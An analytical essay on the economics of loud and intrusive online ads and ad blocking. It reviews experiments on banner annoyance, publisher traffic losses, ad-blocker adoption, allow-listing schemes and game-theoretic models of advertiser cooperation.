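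The forecast is less certain than the experiments behind it. Katz and Allcott infer how strongly advertisers respond to prices by assuming that Meta already chooses its most profitable ad load. They also leave out the possibility that independent platforms would improve their services or attract new rivals. The total benefit to users, advertisers and platforms changes by at most about 1% in any of their scenarios, because people value the platforms far more than they mind the ads.

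The prediction that small publishers carry more ads applies to rivals, so comparing Facebook and Instagram, which have the same owner, cannot test it. Facebook showed about 70 ads an hour in 2024 and Instagram about 58, although people spend less time on Instagram.

### Personalised ads and the value of the medium

Users' willingness to believe ads at all may be a second resource that advertisers share. In *The ad blocking paradox*, an essay first published in 2013 and updated until 2017, Don Marti argues that personalised ads use it up. A personalised ad gets more clicks than the same ad without personalisation, but online advertising as a whole earns less when everyone personalises.

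The argument starts from the idea that an expensive ad signals that its maker trusts the product. Buyers cannot easily judge a product in advance, but they can see that its maker has spent heavily on a magazine page that every reader gets, and that spending pays off only if many customers come back. An ad aimed at one person gives no such assurance, because the user can't tell how much the advertiser has spent or what it has told other people. The advertiser may just be trying to sell that user the last obsolete unit in its warehouse.

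Users also can't tell which ads are personalised, so they discount all of them. An advertiser that refuses to track users still loses credibility because others track them, and it gives up the extra clicks that tracking brings. Each advertiser therefore tracks, even if they would all do better without tracking. In *Ad Blocking*, a set of 2026 course slides, Reagle asks students which dilemma this describes and accepts either the tragedy of the commons or the prisoner's dilemma. The commons is the closer match if many advertisers depend on the same users' trust.

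Publishers may be caught in the same way. Marti quotes a paper by Kox, Straathof and Zwart in which targeting increases competition and lowers websites' profits. Each site still targets as much as possible because it gains by being more accurate than the others. Tracking also makes advertisers less dependent on a publisher to reach its readers. The journalist Walt Mossberg recalled an advertising executive who praised his new site, Recode, but said the firm would advertise there only briefly, use cookies to learn who the readers were, and then follow them to cheaper sites.

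Marti has better evidence that expensive-looking ads signal quality than that tracking makes advertising less valuable. In an experiment by Ambler and Hollier, people saw expensive-looking and degraded versions of the same television commercials, and the apparent expense raised their opinion of the brand's quality. The experiment did not test personalised ads. For the loss of value, Marti relies mostly on comparisons with print. In 2014, print accounted for 5% of Americans' media time and 19% of advertising money, and a 2016 study put the return on a dollar of advertising at $3.94 in magazines and $2.63 for online display ads. These figures cannot show that tracking caused the difference, because magazines differ from websites in many other ways, including who reads them and how closely.

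Tracking can also save attention, since a firm that recognises a user can avoid showing them the same ad twice. Advertisers have not abandoned the internet. About 63% of the world's advertising budget now goes online, according to figures that Katz and Allcott cite. However, advertisers might pay more for each minute of users' time if users trusted what they saw.

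## Who gains and who loses from intrusive ads?

A prisoner's dilemma requires only that every advertiser would do better if all of them were quiet, but the MediaPost columnist who compared loud advertising to one thought that everybody would win if the loud ads stopped. Experiments suggest that loud ads harm users and often publishers too. Whether advertisers lose depends on the kind of loud ad, and some parties probably do better when the market is noisy.

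### Do loud ads work for the advertisers that run them?

When rivals run quiet ads, an advertiser is tempted to run an intrusive one only if it would do better than a quiet one (T > R). Moving banners beside a text often do no better than quiet ones.

In *High-Cost Banner Blindness*, Burke, Hornof and colleagues ran two experiments on how banner ads affect people searching a screen. In the first, 12 adults looked for a four-letter word among 19 others on a screen with two banners. Ordinary animated ads made no measurable difference to their speed, but a word between two banners of flashing text took 4.3 seconds longer to find, an increase of 75%. In the second, people searched a page of news headlines. Animated and still ads both slowed them down compared with grey rectangles, though eye-tracking showed that people rarely looked straight at either kind of ad. They remembered few of the ads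 afterwards, and recalled animated ones less well than still versions that looked the same.

Another eye-tracking study, *Attention to Banner Ads and Their Effectiveness*, found that animated banners attracted less attention than still ones and that animation weakened the effect of attention on memory. In the two-advertiser game, advertisers were tempted to use a loud ad only if it drew at least 1.67 times the attention of a quiet one. An advertiser who knew that an animated banner would draw less attention than a still one would not be tempted to use it.

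In a laboratory experiment summarised by Goldstein and colleagues, Yoo and Kim showed people web pages with still, slow-moving or fast-moving ads. More movement attracted more attention. Moderate movement also improved people's recognition of the ads and their opinion of the brands, but fast movement made both worse.

Participants in Burke and colleagues' first experiment earned bonuses for speed, which gave them a strong reason to ignore everything but their task. Readers with time to spare may notice more. Burke and colleagues describe a study by Pagendarm and Schaumburg in which people browsing aimlessly recalled details from 3 to 17 times as many ads as people who had questions to answer. Even the aimless browsers recalled only one or two of the 16 ads.

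Ads that interrupt seem to work better than ads that only move. Goldfarb and Tucker (2011), in *Online Display Advertising*, used data from a large field experiment to test two ways of making an ad more effective. The first was matching it to the page, as when a car insurer advertises on a motoring site, and the second was making it obtrusive, for instance with a pop-up window or music. Each increased people's stated intention to buy after seeing the ad, but ads that did both were less effective than ads that did only one. *Online Display Advertising* links this to privacy, because the combination failed most clearly among people who refused to give their income and for products where privacy matters most. A car insurer might therefore gain from an ad that covers the screen on a football report, but not from one that does so on a motoring site.

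If loud ads fail even for the advertiser that uses them, there is no dilemma. The advertiser could gain by switching to quieter ads alone, so it needs better measurement rather than an agreement with its rivals. Fast-moving banners are probably an example. Yoo and Kim's results show how a firm that judges these banners by the attention they attract could easily think they were working. Obtrusive formats are a better candidate for a real dilemma, since they appear to persuade people. But stating an intention to buy is much easier than buying, and these experiments varied the ads that each person saw, not the loudness of a whole market. They can therefore show whether an advertiser is tempted to use loud ads, but not whether advertisers are worse off when all of them do so than when none do (R > P).

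### What annoying ads cost a publisher

The two experiments by Goldstein and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of how intrusive ads affect publishers. Both used Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do small tasks for pay.

The first experiment identified annoying ads. Goldstein and colleagues took 72 animated ads and made a still version of each from its last frame. Participants saw a mix of animated and still ads, but never both versions of the same ad, and rated how annoying each one was on a five-point scale. Among the 141 people whose answers counted, the 21 ads rated most annoying were all animated and the 24 rated least annoying were all still. Since both versions of an ad had the same product and advertiser, movement itself must have caused much of the annoyance.

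When participants explained what they disliked, they used words about movement 771 times and words about distraction 558 times. They also often complained that ads were ugly, and used words such as "scam" and "fake" 122 times. One person objected that the dancing wizard in an ad for going to school had nothing to do with school. These comments suggest that annoying ads can also damage the advertiser's reputation.

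In the second experiment, 1,223 people sorted emails into categories such as spam and personal mail. Goldstein and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of three rates of pay (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email) and to pages with two annoying ads, two innocuous ads or none. The annoying ads came from the ten most annoying in the first experiment, and the innocuous ads from the ten least annoying. Participants could stop whenever they liked, just as a user can leave a website, so the researchers used the number of pages they viewed to measure how much the ads put them off.

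| Compared with annoying ads | Extra pages viewed | Cost of the annoying ads per thousand pages | Improvement in sorting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Innocuous ads** | 19% | $1.15 | about 2 percentage points |
| **No ads** | 25% | $1.53 | about 3 percentage points |

Goldstein and colleagues used the three rates of pay to estimate the cost of annoying ads. Raising the pay by 0.2 cents per email led people to view about 16.6 more pages, while removing the annoying ads led them to view about 12.7 more. A raise of about 0.153 cents per email, or $1.53 per thousand pages, would therefore have made up for the ads. Each page carried two ads, so the cost was about 77 cents per thousand ads shown.

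The difference between innocuous ads and no ads was too small to rule out chance. The 19% difference between annoying and innocuous ads is less certain than the 25% difference, because it is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Goldstein and colleagues warn that sorting emails may not resemble reading news or shopping, and that their participants could easily switch to another paid task. They expect the results to apply best where leaving is easy. Leaving a news site is easier than leaving an email service, because changing email provider is a nuisance.

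These sums are the compensation users would need, which differs from what a publisher loses when they leave. If innocuous ads bring in $2 per thousand pages and lead to 19% more pages than annoying ads, annoying ads must bring in $2.38 per thousand pages to earn the publisher as much. The extra 38 cents is well below the $1.15 users would need. The $1.15 matters to a publisher that wants to keep its traffic and has to pay for better content to do so.

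Goldstein and colleagues add that annoying ads often sell for less than ordinary ones. A publisher that could fill the same space with innocuous ads would gain by refusing the annoying ones, whatever other publishers did. But it may have no other ads to fill the space. Suppose a site sells half its space at $4 per thousand impressions and leaves the rest empty, for an average of $2. If it fills the gaps with annoying ads at $2, the average rises to $3. Even if it lost a fifth of its page views, as the 25% difference implies, it would still earn the equivalent of $2.40. This may be why a publisher accepts annoying ads at low prices even when it knows they reduce its page views.

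Intrusive ads also harm the publisher's reputation. *Do Animated Banner Ads Hurt Websites?* (2010) found that animated banners made people sceptical of the website showing them, which lowered their opinion of the site and of the advertised brand.

### Do quieter ads pay over several months?

Google's search engineers have measured how users' response to ads changes over months. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes their method. One group of users sees a changed set of ads, usually for about three months, while another sees the normal ads. Both groups then see the same ads. If the first group clicks less than the second, its members must have learned to ignore ads during the experiment. Google can also track this learning as it happens by showing the changed ads to a fresh group each day and comparing that group's clicks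 with those of people who have seen the changed ads for weeks.

Users' willingness to click rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. According to Google's abstract, *Focus on the Long-Term* measures an ad's quality by its relevance and by the page it leads to. Google changed its auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after clicking. It later cut the number of search ads on phones by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business.

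The result supports restraint, but it comes from search ads, which are mostly text. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the page's design much harder to model than changes in the number or ranking of ads, and most of the loudness discussed here comes from design. Google also has an unusually strong reason to protect its users' willingness to click, because the same people return to its results page day after day. When a small website runs misleading banners, its visitors may come to distrust banners everywhere, which mostly hurts other sites.

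The small website may still lose visitors. Gwern (2017), in *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, tested this on a personal website by switching a banner on and off in random two-day blocks from January to October 2017. The test measured total traffic, which, unlike the length of individual visits, also reflects whether readers share the site with others. Gwern estimated from 380,140 page views that the banner reduced traffic by 9.7%, and would have reduced it by 14% if no readers had used ad blockers.

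The estimate depends on some statistical corrections. The switch followed the date on each reader's device, so readers in other time zones sometimes saw ads on days meant to be ad-free, and Gwern had to correct for this using the number of ads shown. Traffic also jumped whenever a popular site linked to an article. A loss of 9.7% is surprisingly large for an ordinary banner above the title.

Gwern removed the banner, which had earned about $360 a year. The site had 635,123 page views in 2016, so the banner earned less than 0.06 cents per view. Each view was worth 2 cents to Gwern, who wanted readers for reasons other than ad revenue. Most commercial publishers are in a different position, because a page view without ads earns them nothing unless the reader pays. Losing a tenth of its audience may be a good reason for an ad-funded site to show fewer or quieter ads, but it isn't a reason to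 abandon them.

Gwern also reviews much larger experiments. In one, the music service Pandora tested about 2.7, 3.6 and 5.0 ads an hour on 34 million listeners. After 21 months, those with the most ads listened 2.8% less than the middle group, and those with the fewest listened 1.7% more. Most of the loss came from people listening on fewer days or quitting.

Audio ads are clearly intrusive because they interrupt the music, but Pandora's loss of listening looks bearable. If it went from 3.6 to 5.0 ads an hour, an increase of 38%, and listening fell by 2.8%, it would still play about 34% more ads in total. It would earn more from them unless the price per ad fell by about a quarter. Extra ads looked less worthwhile in LinkedIn's experiment on 102 million users of its app, which compared one ad in every three, six or nine feed items. More ads discouraged people from using the feed and, as Gwern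 reads the results, hardly increased revenue.

One smaller study suggests that most of the harm to publishers may come from showing ads at all, rather than from how intrusive the ads are. McCoy and colleagues showed 536 students a website with or without ads, and those who saw none gave ratings about 11% higher for their willingness to return to it or recommend it. Even the least annoying format, an ad placed within the page, accounted for a drop of about 9%. If that is right, replacing pop-ups with less intrusive ads would recover only a small part of the publisher's loss. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, however, innocuous ads had almost no effect on when people left. That experiment may be the better guide, because it measured what people did, while McCoy's students only predicted what they would do.

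### What users lose

Ads can slow users down and distract them even when they ignore the ads. With ads present, participants took longer to find headlines in Burke and colleagues' study and sorted emails less accurately in Goldstein and colleagues' study. In *Investigating the influence of ads on user search performance, behaviour, and experience*, participants found about as many relevant documents with ads as without them, but took significantly longer. Without ads, they were less frustrated and learned up to 38% more, as measured by a recall test.

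People also say they dislike ads. In a 2019 survey of 500 Americans by Gwern, 47% chose the strongest available answer, that internet ads annoy them greatly and that they avoid websites with ads. Since most large websites carry ads, few of these respondents can avoid them all. A better test of people's dislike is how much less they value a service when it shows ads.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) ran that test on Facebook in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. Since 2013, the company has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of its users in the newsfeed, the list of posts people see when they open the app. In the spring of 2022, the researchers offered users in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to stay off Facebook for a month. To give people a reason to answer honestly, they told participants that some of those who accepted would be paid. More people refuse a low offer than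 a high one, so the researchers could use the answers of 53,083 users to find the price at which half would refuse.

That price was $31.95 a month for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them. The difference of about 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant difference in any region, or among people who had used Facebook for longer or spent more time on it.

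This does not show that the ads do users no harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from users valuing Facebook $1.25 a month more with ads to valuing it $3.06 a month less (the paper prints the interval with its signs reversed). The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least $3.18 a month, which by coincidence was also Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide. The nuisance to an average user could therefore be nearly as large as the revenue without the study detecting it. In the United States and Canada, where Facebook earned about $16 per user, the nuisance was probably much smaller than the revenue. A separate survey by Benzell and Collis, which Gwern cites, found that Americans would pay an average of about $2.50 a month for Facebook without ads, an amount within the experiment's confidence interval.

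People who saw ads also spent about 9% less time on Facebook. They may have found the feed less interesting, or they may have followed the ads to shops. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot tell which, and regard the valuations as the better measure of welfare. Their result applies to one person losing ads while everyone else keeps them. If nobody saw ads, Facebook would have less money to spend on the service, and the prices of advertised products might change. Five of the seven authors worked for Meta during the research.

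Newsfeed ads are a poor test of intrusive ads because they sit between posts, and a user can scroll past them without finding a close button. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this format, together with Facebook's efforts to match ads to users, may limit the harm. Their experiment also compares ads with no ads, while the prisoner's dilemma concerns loud ads and quiet ones. The closest result is from Goldstein and colleagues, who also found no clear difference between innocuous ads and no ads. The two studies are compatible if quiet ads harm users little and loud ads harm them more.

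Some ads may be useful. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* reports that critics see search ads as intrusive and sometimes scammy, while others find them convenient. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang in which search ads increased people's use of the search engine. Someone looking for a plumber may want to see a plumber's ad, but is unlikely to want it to cover the results.

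### Who might prefer the noise

A little-known firm may prefer a market where all ads are loud. Suppose an established insurer and a new one advertise on the same page. When both ads are quiet, users look mostly at the name they know, so the established firm gets 80 units of attention and the newcomer gets 20. If loudness cancels the advantage of a familiar name and reduces total attention to 60, two loud ads get 30 units each. The established firm loses 50 units, but the newcomer gains 10 and has no reason to agree to quieter ads. Loud ads would leave it worse off only if total attention fell below 40. In the Tullock contest, the stronger firm could prefer to fight because the alternative was an even split, but here the quiet outcome already favours the stronger firm.

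Deceptive advertisers have less to lose from annoying people because they don't depend on repeat customers. Suppose a fake virus warning costs $2 per thousand impressions, and one person in 10,000 pays $50 to remove the imaginary virus. For every 10,000 impressions, the advertiser spends $20 and makes a $30 profit, and annoying the other 9,999 people costs it nothing. The advertiser would still prefer all other ads to be quiet and honest, because users might then be less suspicious and the warning might fool more of them.

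A publisher near failure that expects to shut down or sell its site within a few months can take the early gain from an intrusive format and avoid the later loss of users. In Goldstein and colleagues' model, the most profitable plan can even be to let the audience fall to zero. Such a publisher also benefits if other sites are just as intrusive, since its users then have less reason to leave. But users may take the ads as a warning, and Goldstein and colleagues suggest they might wonder why they should trust their email to a site so desperate for cash.

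Companies that sell advertising also have a more general reason to want advertisers to compete, since they can profit from the advertisers' prisoner's dilemma. When two firms compete for a prize of 100 in the Tullock contest, they spend 50 between them. If that money buys ad space, it goes to publishers and intermediaries. An exchange that keeps a fifth of it earns 10, but would earn nothing if the firms agreed not to advertise. If the MediaPost columnist's figures are right, the ban on televised cigarette advertising had the same effect as such an agreement, at the television networks' expense.

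Firms that rely on intrusive formats have even more at stake, as Kargo did when pop-ups were a large part of its business. Streaming services may also gain from ads that viewers dislike, because irritating ads give viewers more reason to pay extra for an ad-free version. A service considering less irritating ads would have to weigh the lost ad-free subscriptions against the viewers that irritating ads might drive away.

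## What does ad blocking do to the contest?

In the games so far, users who dislike an ad can only look away or leave the page. An ad blocker, usually a small program added to the browser, gives them another choice. It removes ads from nearly every site they visit, including sites whose ads never bothered them.

Other sites' loud ads therefore hurt a considerate publisher too. Gruber made this point in 2010 about Ars Technica, where about 40% of readers were blocking ads, according to Nieman Lab. Gruber doubted that many of them had installed a blocker because of Ars Technica's own ads.

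### A loss shared by a hundred sites

Suppose 100 equal sites each earn $1,000 a month from quiet ads. A site that switches to loud ads earns an extra $100, but its ads drive some users to install blockers. Those users visit all 100 sites, so the blocking costs each site $5 a month, or $500 in total. The loud site still comes out $95 ahead because the other 99 sites bear $495 of the loss.

| | Other 99 sites are quiet | Other 99 sites are loud |
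|---|---|---|
| **Site is quiet** | $1,000 | $505 |
| **Site is loud** | $1,095 | $600 |

A site earns $95 more by running loud ads, whatever the other sites do, so all 100 sites run them and end up with $600 each. This is both a prisoner's dilemma and a tragedy of the commons. The shared resource is users' willingness to browse without an ad blocker, which is separate from the limited attention that causes congestion among publishers. Someone who owned more than 20 of the sites would run quiet ads on them, because each site with loud ads would cost the owner more than $100 in blocked ads.

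This resource may also recover more slowly than grass. If all the sites went back to quiet ads, users with blockers would not notice, because they no longer see the ads.

The example assumes that people install blockers because of ads they have seen on other sites. Ken Fisher, the founder of Ars Technica, said in 2016 that most people who blocked ads there did so because other sites had irritated them. A 2017 survey by PageFair, a firm that measured ad blocking, asked people their main reason for using a blocker. Security was the most common answer (30%), followed by interruption (29%), slow pages (16%), too many ads (14%) and privacy (6%). Of those surveyed, 77% were willing to see some kinds of ad. Many of these people might have put up with a web of quiet ads, but some would want a blocker anyway.

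### How many people block ads

*Sheep's clothing, wolfish impact* (Roongta, Jose and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate by the market-data publisher DataReportal that nearly a billion people used an ad blocker in 2024. The paper equates this with about 40% of internet users, which cannot be right, because more than five billion people were online and a billion is less than 20% of that. It also quotes an estimate that blocking cost publishers about $54 billion that year, or about 7% of its $740 billion figure for the value of the whole digital advertising industry. The share of revenue lost was therefore smaller than the share of people blocking, probably in part because many people block ads on only one of their devices.

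Estimates of ad blocker use depend heavily on the method. GlobalWebIndex put the share of internet users with blockers at 47% in 2019, while eMarketer put it at 26.4% in the United States in 2020. Early counts based on downloads of blocking lists were lower still. To learn how blocking affects a particular site, researchers have to measure it on that site.

### What happened to heavily blocked sites

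Shiller, Waldfogel and Ryan (2017), in *Will Ad Blocking Break the Internet?*, studied how ad blocking affected traffic to 2,574 websites. They compared the share of each site's visitors who blocked ads, recorded by PageFair's software, with the site's traffic rank from the web-traffic company Alexa. Over the 35 months from June 2013, each additional percentage point of visitors blocking ads worsened a site's rank by about 0.63%. They used the usual relation between rank and page views to convert this into a 0.67% loss of traffic.

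A site where 12% of visitors block ads, roughly the average in the study, would lose about 8% of its traffic. It would also earn nothing from the 12% of remaining visitors who block ads, so its revenue would fall by about 19% (0.92 × 0.88 = 0.81). The researchers had no revenue data, and this calculation assumes that revenue is proportional to unblocked visits.

Their explanation is that sites with less revenue spent less on content, so fewer people visited. The published version, *The effect of ad blocking on website traffic and quality* (2018), adds that the affected sites provided less content over time.

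A declining site might instead have driven its visitors to block ads. Shiller and colleagues offer three arguments against this. People generally install a blocker for all their browsing, not for one site. The sites that later had the most blocking were not already declining. In the first seven months, those sites gained traffic relative to the others, as one would expect if blockers made them more pleasant to visit before the cuts in content began.

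The third argument relies on differences in ad blocking between countries. Blocking was more common in Germany, for example, so a site with many German visitors was more exposed for reasons unrelated to its quality. The three estimates based on these differences were larger than the main one, but two were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The other was clearer, though the researchers had to fill in missing data on where some sites' visitors came from.

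The loss was concentrated among smaller sites. For the 20% of sites with the most traffic, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. Large sites often sell some ads directly to advertisers, for about five times the price of ads sold automatically. As long as enough unblocked visits remain to fill those contracts, blocking removes only the cheaper ads.

Johnny Ryan, one of the three authors, worked for PageFair, which sold technology for showing ads that blockers could not remove and so had a commercial interest in the finding. PageFair (2017) published the results in a white paper. The company could check the study for accuracy but did not control its conclusions, and the other two authors received no payment. The sites in the study had chosen to use PageFair's software, so they may have been unusually worried about blocking. Since a rank only compares sites with each other, the study can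 show that heavily blocked sites fell relative to lightly blocked ones, but not how much traffic the web as a whole lost.

The initial rise in traffic agrees with a study of individual readers. Yan, Miller and Skiera (2020), in *How Does the Adoption of Ad Blockers Affect News Consumption?*, followed 79,856 registered users of a European news site for 16 weeks in 2015. Those who began blocking ads read 21.5% to 43.3% more articles than similar users who did not, mainly because they came back more often. The site ran only standard banners, about three to an article, so even fairly unobtrusive ads may have put readers off.

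The two findings are compatible. Readers with a blocker enjoy the site more at first, and the site may take years to decline from lost revenue. Yan and colleagues' study was too short to show such a decline. The extra articles they read earned the publisher nothing from ads, although a publisher that sells subscriptions might turn these more loyal readers into customers.

### Can blockers make publishers richer?

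*The Beneficial Effects of Ad Blockers* (Despotakis, Ravi and Srinivasan, 2020) argues that publishers may earn more when some users block ads. In its model, two sites compete for users, some of whom have blockers and mind ads more than the rest. Each site can show ads and allow blockers, show ads and ban blockers, or charge a fee for an ad-free site.

Without blockers, the sites compete for everyone, and the users who hate ads force both sites to show fewer ads. Once those users have blockers, the sites compete only for the more tolerant users and can show them more ads. In equilibrium, each site's ad level is one divided by the average sensitivity of the users who see ads.

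Suppose each unit of advertising bothers 75 out of 100 users by 0.5 and the other 25 by 2, for an average of 0.875. When ad blockers become available, the 25 who are bothered more install them, and the average among users who still see ads falls to 0.5.

| | No blockers exist | Both sites allow blockers |
|---|---|---|
| **Ad level on each site** | 1.14 | 2 |
| **Users who see ads on each site** | 50 | 37.5 |
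| **Revenue of each site** | 57 | 75 |

Each site loses a quarter of its ad audience but earns about a third more. Users as a group also gain, because their total annoyance falls from 100 to 75, but the 75 who still see ads are worse off. In the model, ad blocking raises ad revenue only if the users who block mind ads more than 2 + b times as much as the others (2.33 in this example), where b is the number of users who block divided by the number who don't. Ads must also bother the tolerant users little enough that the sites would not earn more from subscriptions.

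Blocking therefore makes ads louder for the people who still see them. In practice, the louder ads might drive some of these people to install blockers too, but the main model leaves this out because it takes the number of users with blockers as given. Shiller and colleagues note that an earlier model by Anderson and Gans allows for a downward spiral, in which blocking leads sites to carry more ads and become less appealing.

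### Why another model reaches the opposite result

In *Essays on Digital Advertising*, Gritckevich (2021) presents a model, developed with Zsolt Katona and Miklos Sarvary, in which ad blocking usually harms both publishers and users. A single publisher first decides how much to spend on content. A profit-seeking ad blocker then promises its users fewer ads and charges the publisher to let the remaining ads through. Because the blocker can threaten to block every ad, it can demand all the revenue the publisher earns from the blocker's users.

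Letting through fewer ads attracts more users to the blocker but brings in less money from each. If users differ as widely as possible in how much they mind ads and how much they value content, the blocker shows its users about 42% as many ads as other users see. The publisher expects to lose ad revenue to the blocker, so it spends less on content from the start.

Ad blocking always makes some users better off, including those who would not have visited the site without a blocker. But total consumer surplus falls unless users are nearly alike. This surplus is the benefit users get from the content, minus their annoyance at ads and the trouble of installing a blocker. Even if all users value the content equally, the surplus rises only if the most tolerant user minds ads at least 78% as much as the least tolerant one and most users find a blocker too much trouble to install. Users who are nearly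 alike had little surplus to lose, because the publisher could already show them almost as many ads as they would bear.

Gritckevich attributes the disagreement with Despotakis and colleagues to the ad blocker's motives. Their main model treats the blocker as a free tool, while Gritckevich treats it as a firm that takes a share of publishers' revenue. This cannot be the whole explanation, because publishers earn nothing from users with blockers in either model. They show those users no ads in the first model and give the blocker the proceeds in the second.

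Competition seems to matter more. In Despotakis and colleagues' model, the two sites gain because, once the users most sensitive to ads have blockers, neither site has to limit its ads to win them from the other. Gritckevich's single publisher has no rival, so it can't gain this way. When Gritckevich adds more publishers, the harm to content remains, and a blocker that deals with all of them tends to increase the competition between them. The models also differ in that every user in Despotakis and colleagues' model visits one of the two sites, while Gritckevich's users stop coming if the content isn't worth the ads.

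In both models, content improves or declines with revenue. When Despotakis and colleagues add creators who share the sites' income, blockers can improve content because in their model blockers can raise that income. Shiller and colleagues found less content and fewer visits, which fits Gritckevich's prediction better, at least for smaller sites. Their evidence does not test the part of the prediction about fees, since losing the ads could by itself produce the same result.

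Neither model lets advertisers respond to ad blockers by making better ads. *Ad Blockers and Ad Quality* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) adds this choice and finds that blockers can benefit every party, depending on what different users gain and lose from ads.

### Paying to let quieter ads through

The fees in Gritckevich's model are based on a real practice called allow-listing, in which a blocker lets through ads that meet its rules. Eyeo, the German company behind Adblock Plus, introduced the best-known version, Acceptable Ads, in 2011. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) recount in *Agentic AI* that publishers and advertisers challenged ad blocking in German courts, which upheld both the blocking and the allow-listing fees.

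The Acceptable Ads Committee now maintains the rules. Ads must stay out of the way of the content, look clearly different from it, and keep within size limits. Companies pay a licence fee if the scheme brings them more than 10 million extra impressions a month, and the rest take part free. Adblock Plus lets these ads through unless the user changes a setting. According to Roongta and colleagues, Adblock Plus had over 300 million users in 2023, and the scheme included more than 48,000 publishers.

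Allow-listing could reward quiet sites, which blocking otherwise penalizes. Suppose, in the 100-site example, that every blocker lets quiet ads through for a fee of 30% of the revenue this saves. If the other 99 sites are loud, a site now earns about $850 by being quiet, up from $505, and still earns $600 by being loud. But if the other 99 are quiet, few people have blockers, and a site still earns more by being loud ($1,095) than by being quiet ($1,000). Sites gain by becoming loud until 28 have done so, and then the rest earn more by staying quiet. At that point each of the 100 sites earns about $960, compared with $600 when all were loud.

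Despotakis and colleagues also find that paying for allow-listing can leave publishers better off than if blockers had never existed, provided that some users with blockers mind ads much less than others. But Gritckevich finds that if users differ widely, both they and the publisher do better when the blocker charges users instead, though still worse than with no blocker. The blocker has no reason to change because it would earn less. In Columbia Business School's *Online Content and the Ad Blocking Problem*, Sarvary says that blockers claim to control the quality of ads, but in practice "they are taking a fee from the publisher's revenues".

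Quality control also depends on enforcement. If a loud ad can pass as a quiet one, a site gets the extra revenue from loudness without losing the users who have blockers. North Carolina State University's *Study Finds Flaws in Tools Used to Enforce Online Ad Standards* reports that Ahsan Zafar and Anupam Das tested 10,000 popular websites on the scheme's list and found that 991, about 10%, showed at least one ad that broke the rules. The most common violations were oversized ads and ads that covered part of the content.

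Zafar and Das blame filtering rules that are too general, some of which don't check an ad's size. The advertisers may not have known they were breaking the standard. Stricter filters would have brought 32% of the 991 sites into compliance, though they also blocked slightly more of the ads that followed the rules. The study counted sites with any violation, so it does not show that 10% of the ads were too attention-grabbing.

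An ad that doesn't interrupt people can still be deceptive or unsuitable. Roongta and colleagues compared the ads shown with Adblock Plus to those shown with no blocker in the United States and Germany, and used a language model to classify the ads. People using Adblock Plus saw 13.6% more problematic ads, a category that includes scams, exaggerated claims, content unsuitable for the audience and annoying formats. They suggest that the cost of meeting the rules may put off better ad networks and leave more room for worse ones. If so, allow-listing may protect users from interruption while making the ads they see more likely to be deceptive.

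### The contest between sites and blockers

Publishers can also refuse to serve people who block ads. To detect a blocker, a site may, for example, add a harmless element that resembles an ad and check whether it disappears. The site can then ask the visitor to switch off the blocker, or hide the article until they do.

A site that bans ad blockers alone may just lose visitors. In PageFair's 2017 survey, 74% of people with blockers said they left sites that locked them out. When the German newspaper *Bild* banned blockers in 2015, its traffic rank worsened by about 10% over three months compared with similar sites. A ban would work better if rivals joined in, because users would have fewer places to go. About 20 publishers, 90% of those in Sweden, planned to ban blockers together in August 2016, but had not done so by September.

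Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, divide the technical contest between sites and ad blockers into three parts. Sites disguise ads, which blockers learn to recognise. Sites also try to detect blockers, which try to hide. Finally, blockers try to disable the detection code, which sites disguise too. They expect the contest to favour users, for two reasons. The law requires ads to be recognisable to people, so a blocker can look for the same labels a person would. The browser also gives the blocker more power than the code on a web page, so a site can evade the blocker but cannot switch it off.

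The second reason holds only if users control their browsers. In 2019, Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions, later released as Manifest V3. The old system let a blocker examine each request a page made and decide whether to stop it. The new one makes the blocker submit its rules in advance and limits how many it can use. Google said this would improve security and speed, but Gamba and colleagues point out that Google earns money from the ads that blockers target and had built its own filter for intrusive ads into Chrome. Developers disagree about how much blocking power the new system removes. Firefox kept the old system, and uBlock Origin, a blocker that rejects allow-listing fees, still works fully there.

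## Can the industry agree on quieter ads?

Publishers could also give people less reason to block ads by agreeing with advertisers to run quieter ones. Such an agreement cannot hold in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but firms that advertise in the same market compete month after month, and one that breaks the agreement may later lose more than it gained.

### When a promise can hold

Suppose the insurer and the film studio are again in the market where a lone loud ad earns 60 a month, two quiet ads earn 50 each and two loud ads earn 30 each. They agree to run quiet ads, and each will switch permanently to loud ads if the other ever runs one. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. If the insurer breaks the agreement, it earns 10 more in the first month and 20 less in every month after that.

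Let δ be the weight the insurer gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. The month after next then counts for δ², and so on. Staying quiet earns R every month, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking the agreement earns T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Staying quiet is at least as good if

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 10/30, or one third. A firm that discounts the future at 20% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.98, well above this threshold. Two established rivals that can see each other's ads should therefore be able to stay quiet. However, both being loud for ever is also an equilibrium, and they may start there.

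The threshold rises with the number of advertisers. On the page with ten ads, each advertiser got 10 units of attention when all were quiet and 6 when all were loud, while the first to go loud got 24. The same formula gives a threshold of 14/18, or 78%.

The threat of punishment also becomes less credible. Among the 100 websites in the ad-blocking example, one loud site cost each of the others $5 a month. To punish it, the other 99 would have to go loud too, and each site's revenue would drop from $995 a month to $600. They might well tolerate the loud site instead, and a site that expects this won't be deterred by the threat.

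Newcomers are another difficulty. A firm that plans to be gone next month has a δ close to zero, so no threat about the future can deter it, and its loud ad would stand out most in a quiet market. New sites are also getting cheaper to make. PPC Land reports that impressions on "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to carry ads, rose by 19% in 2023 as generative AI cut the cost of producing them.

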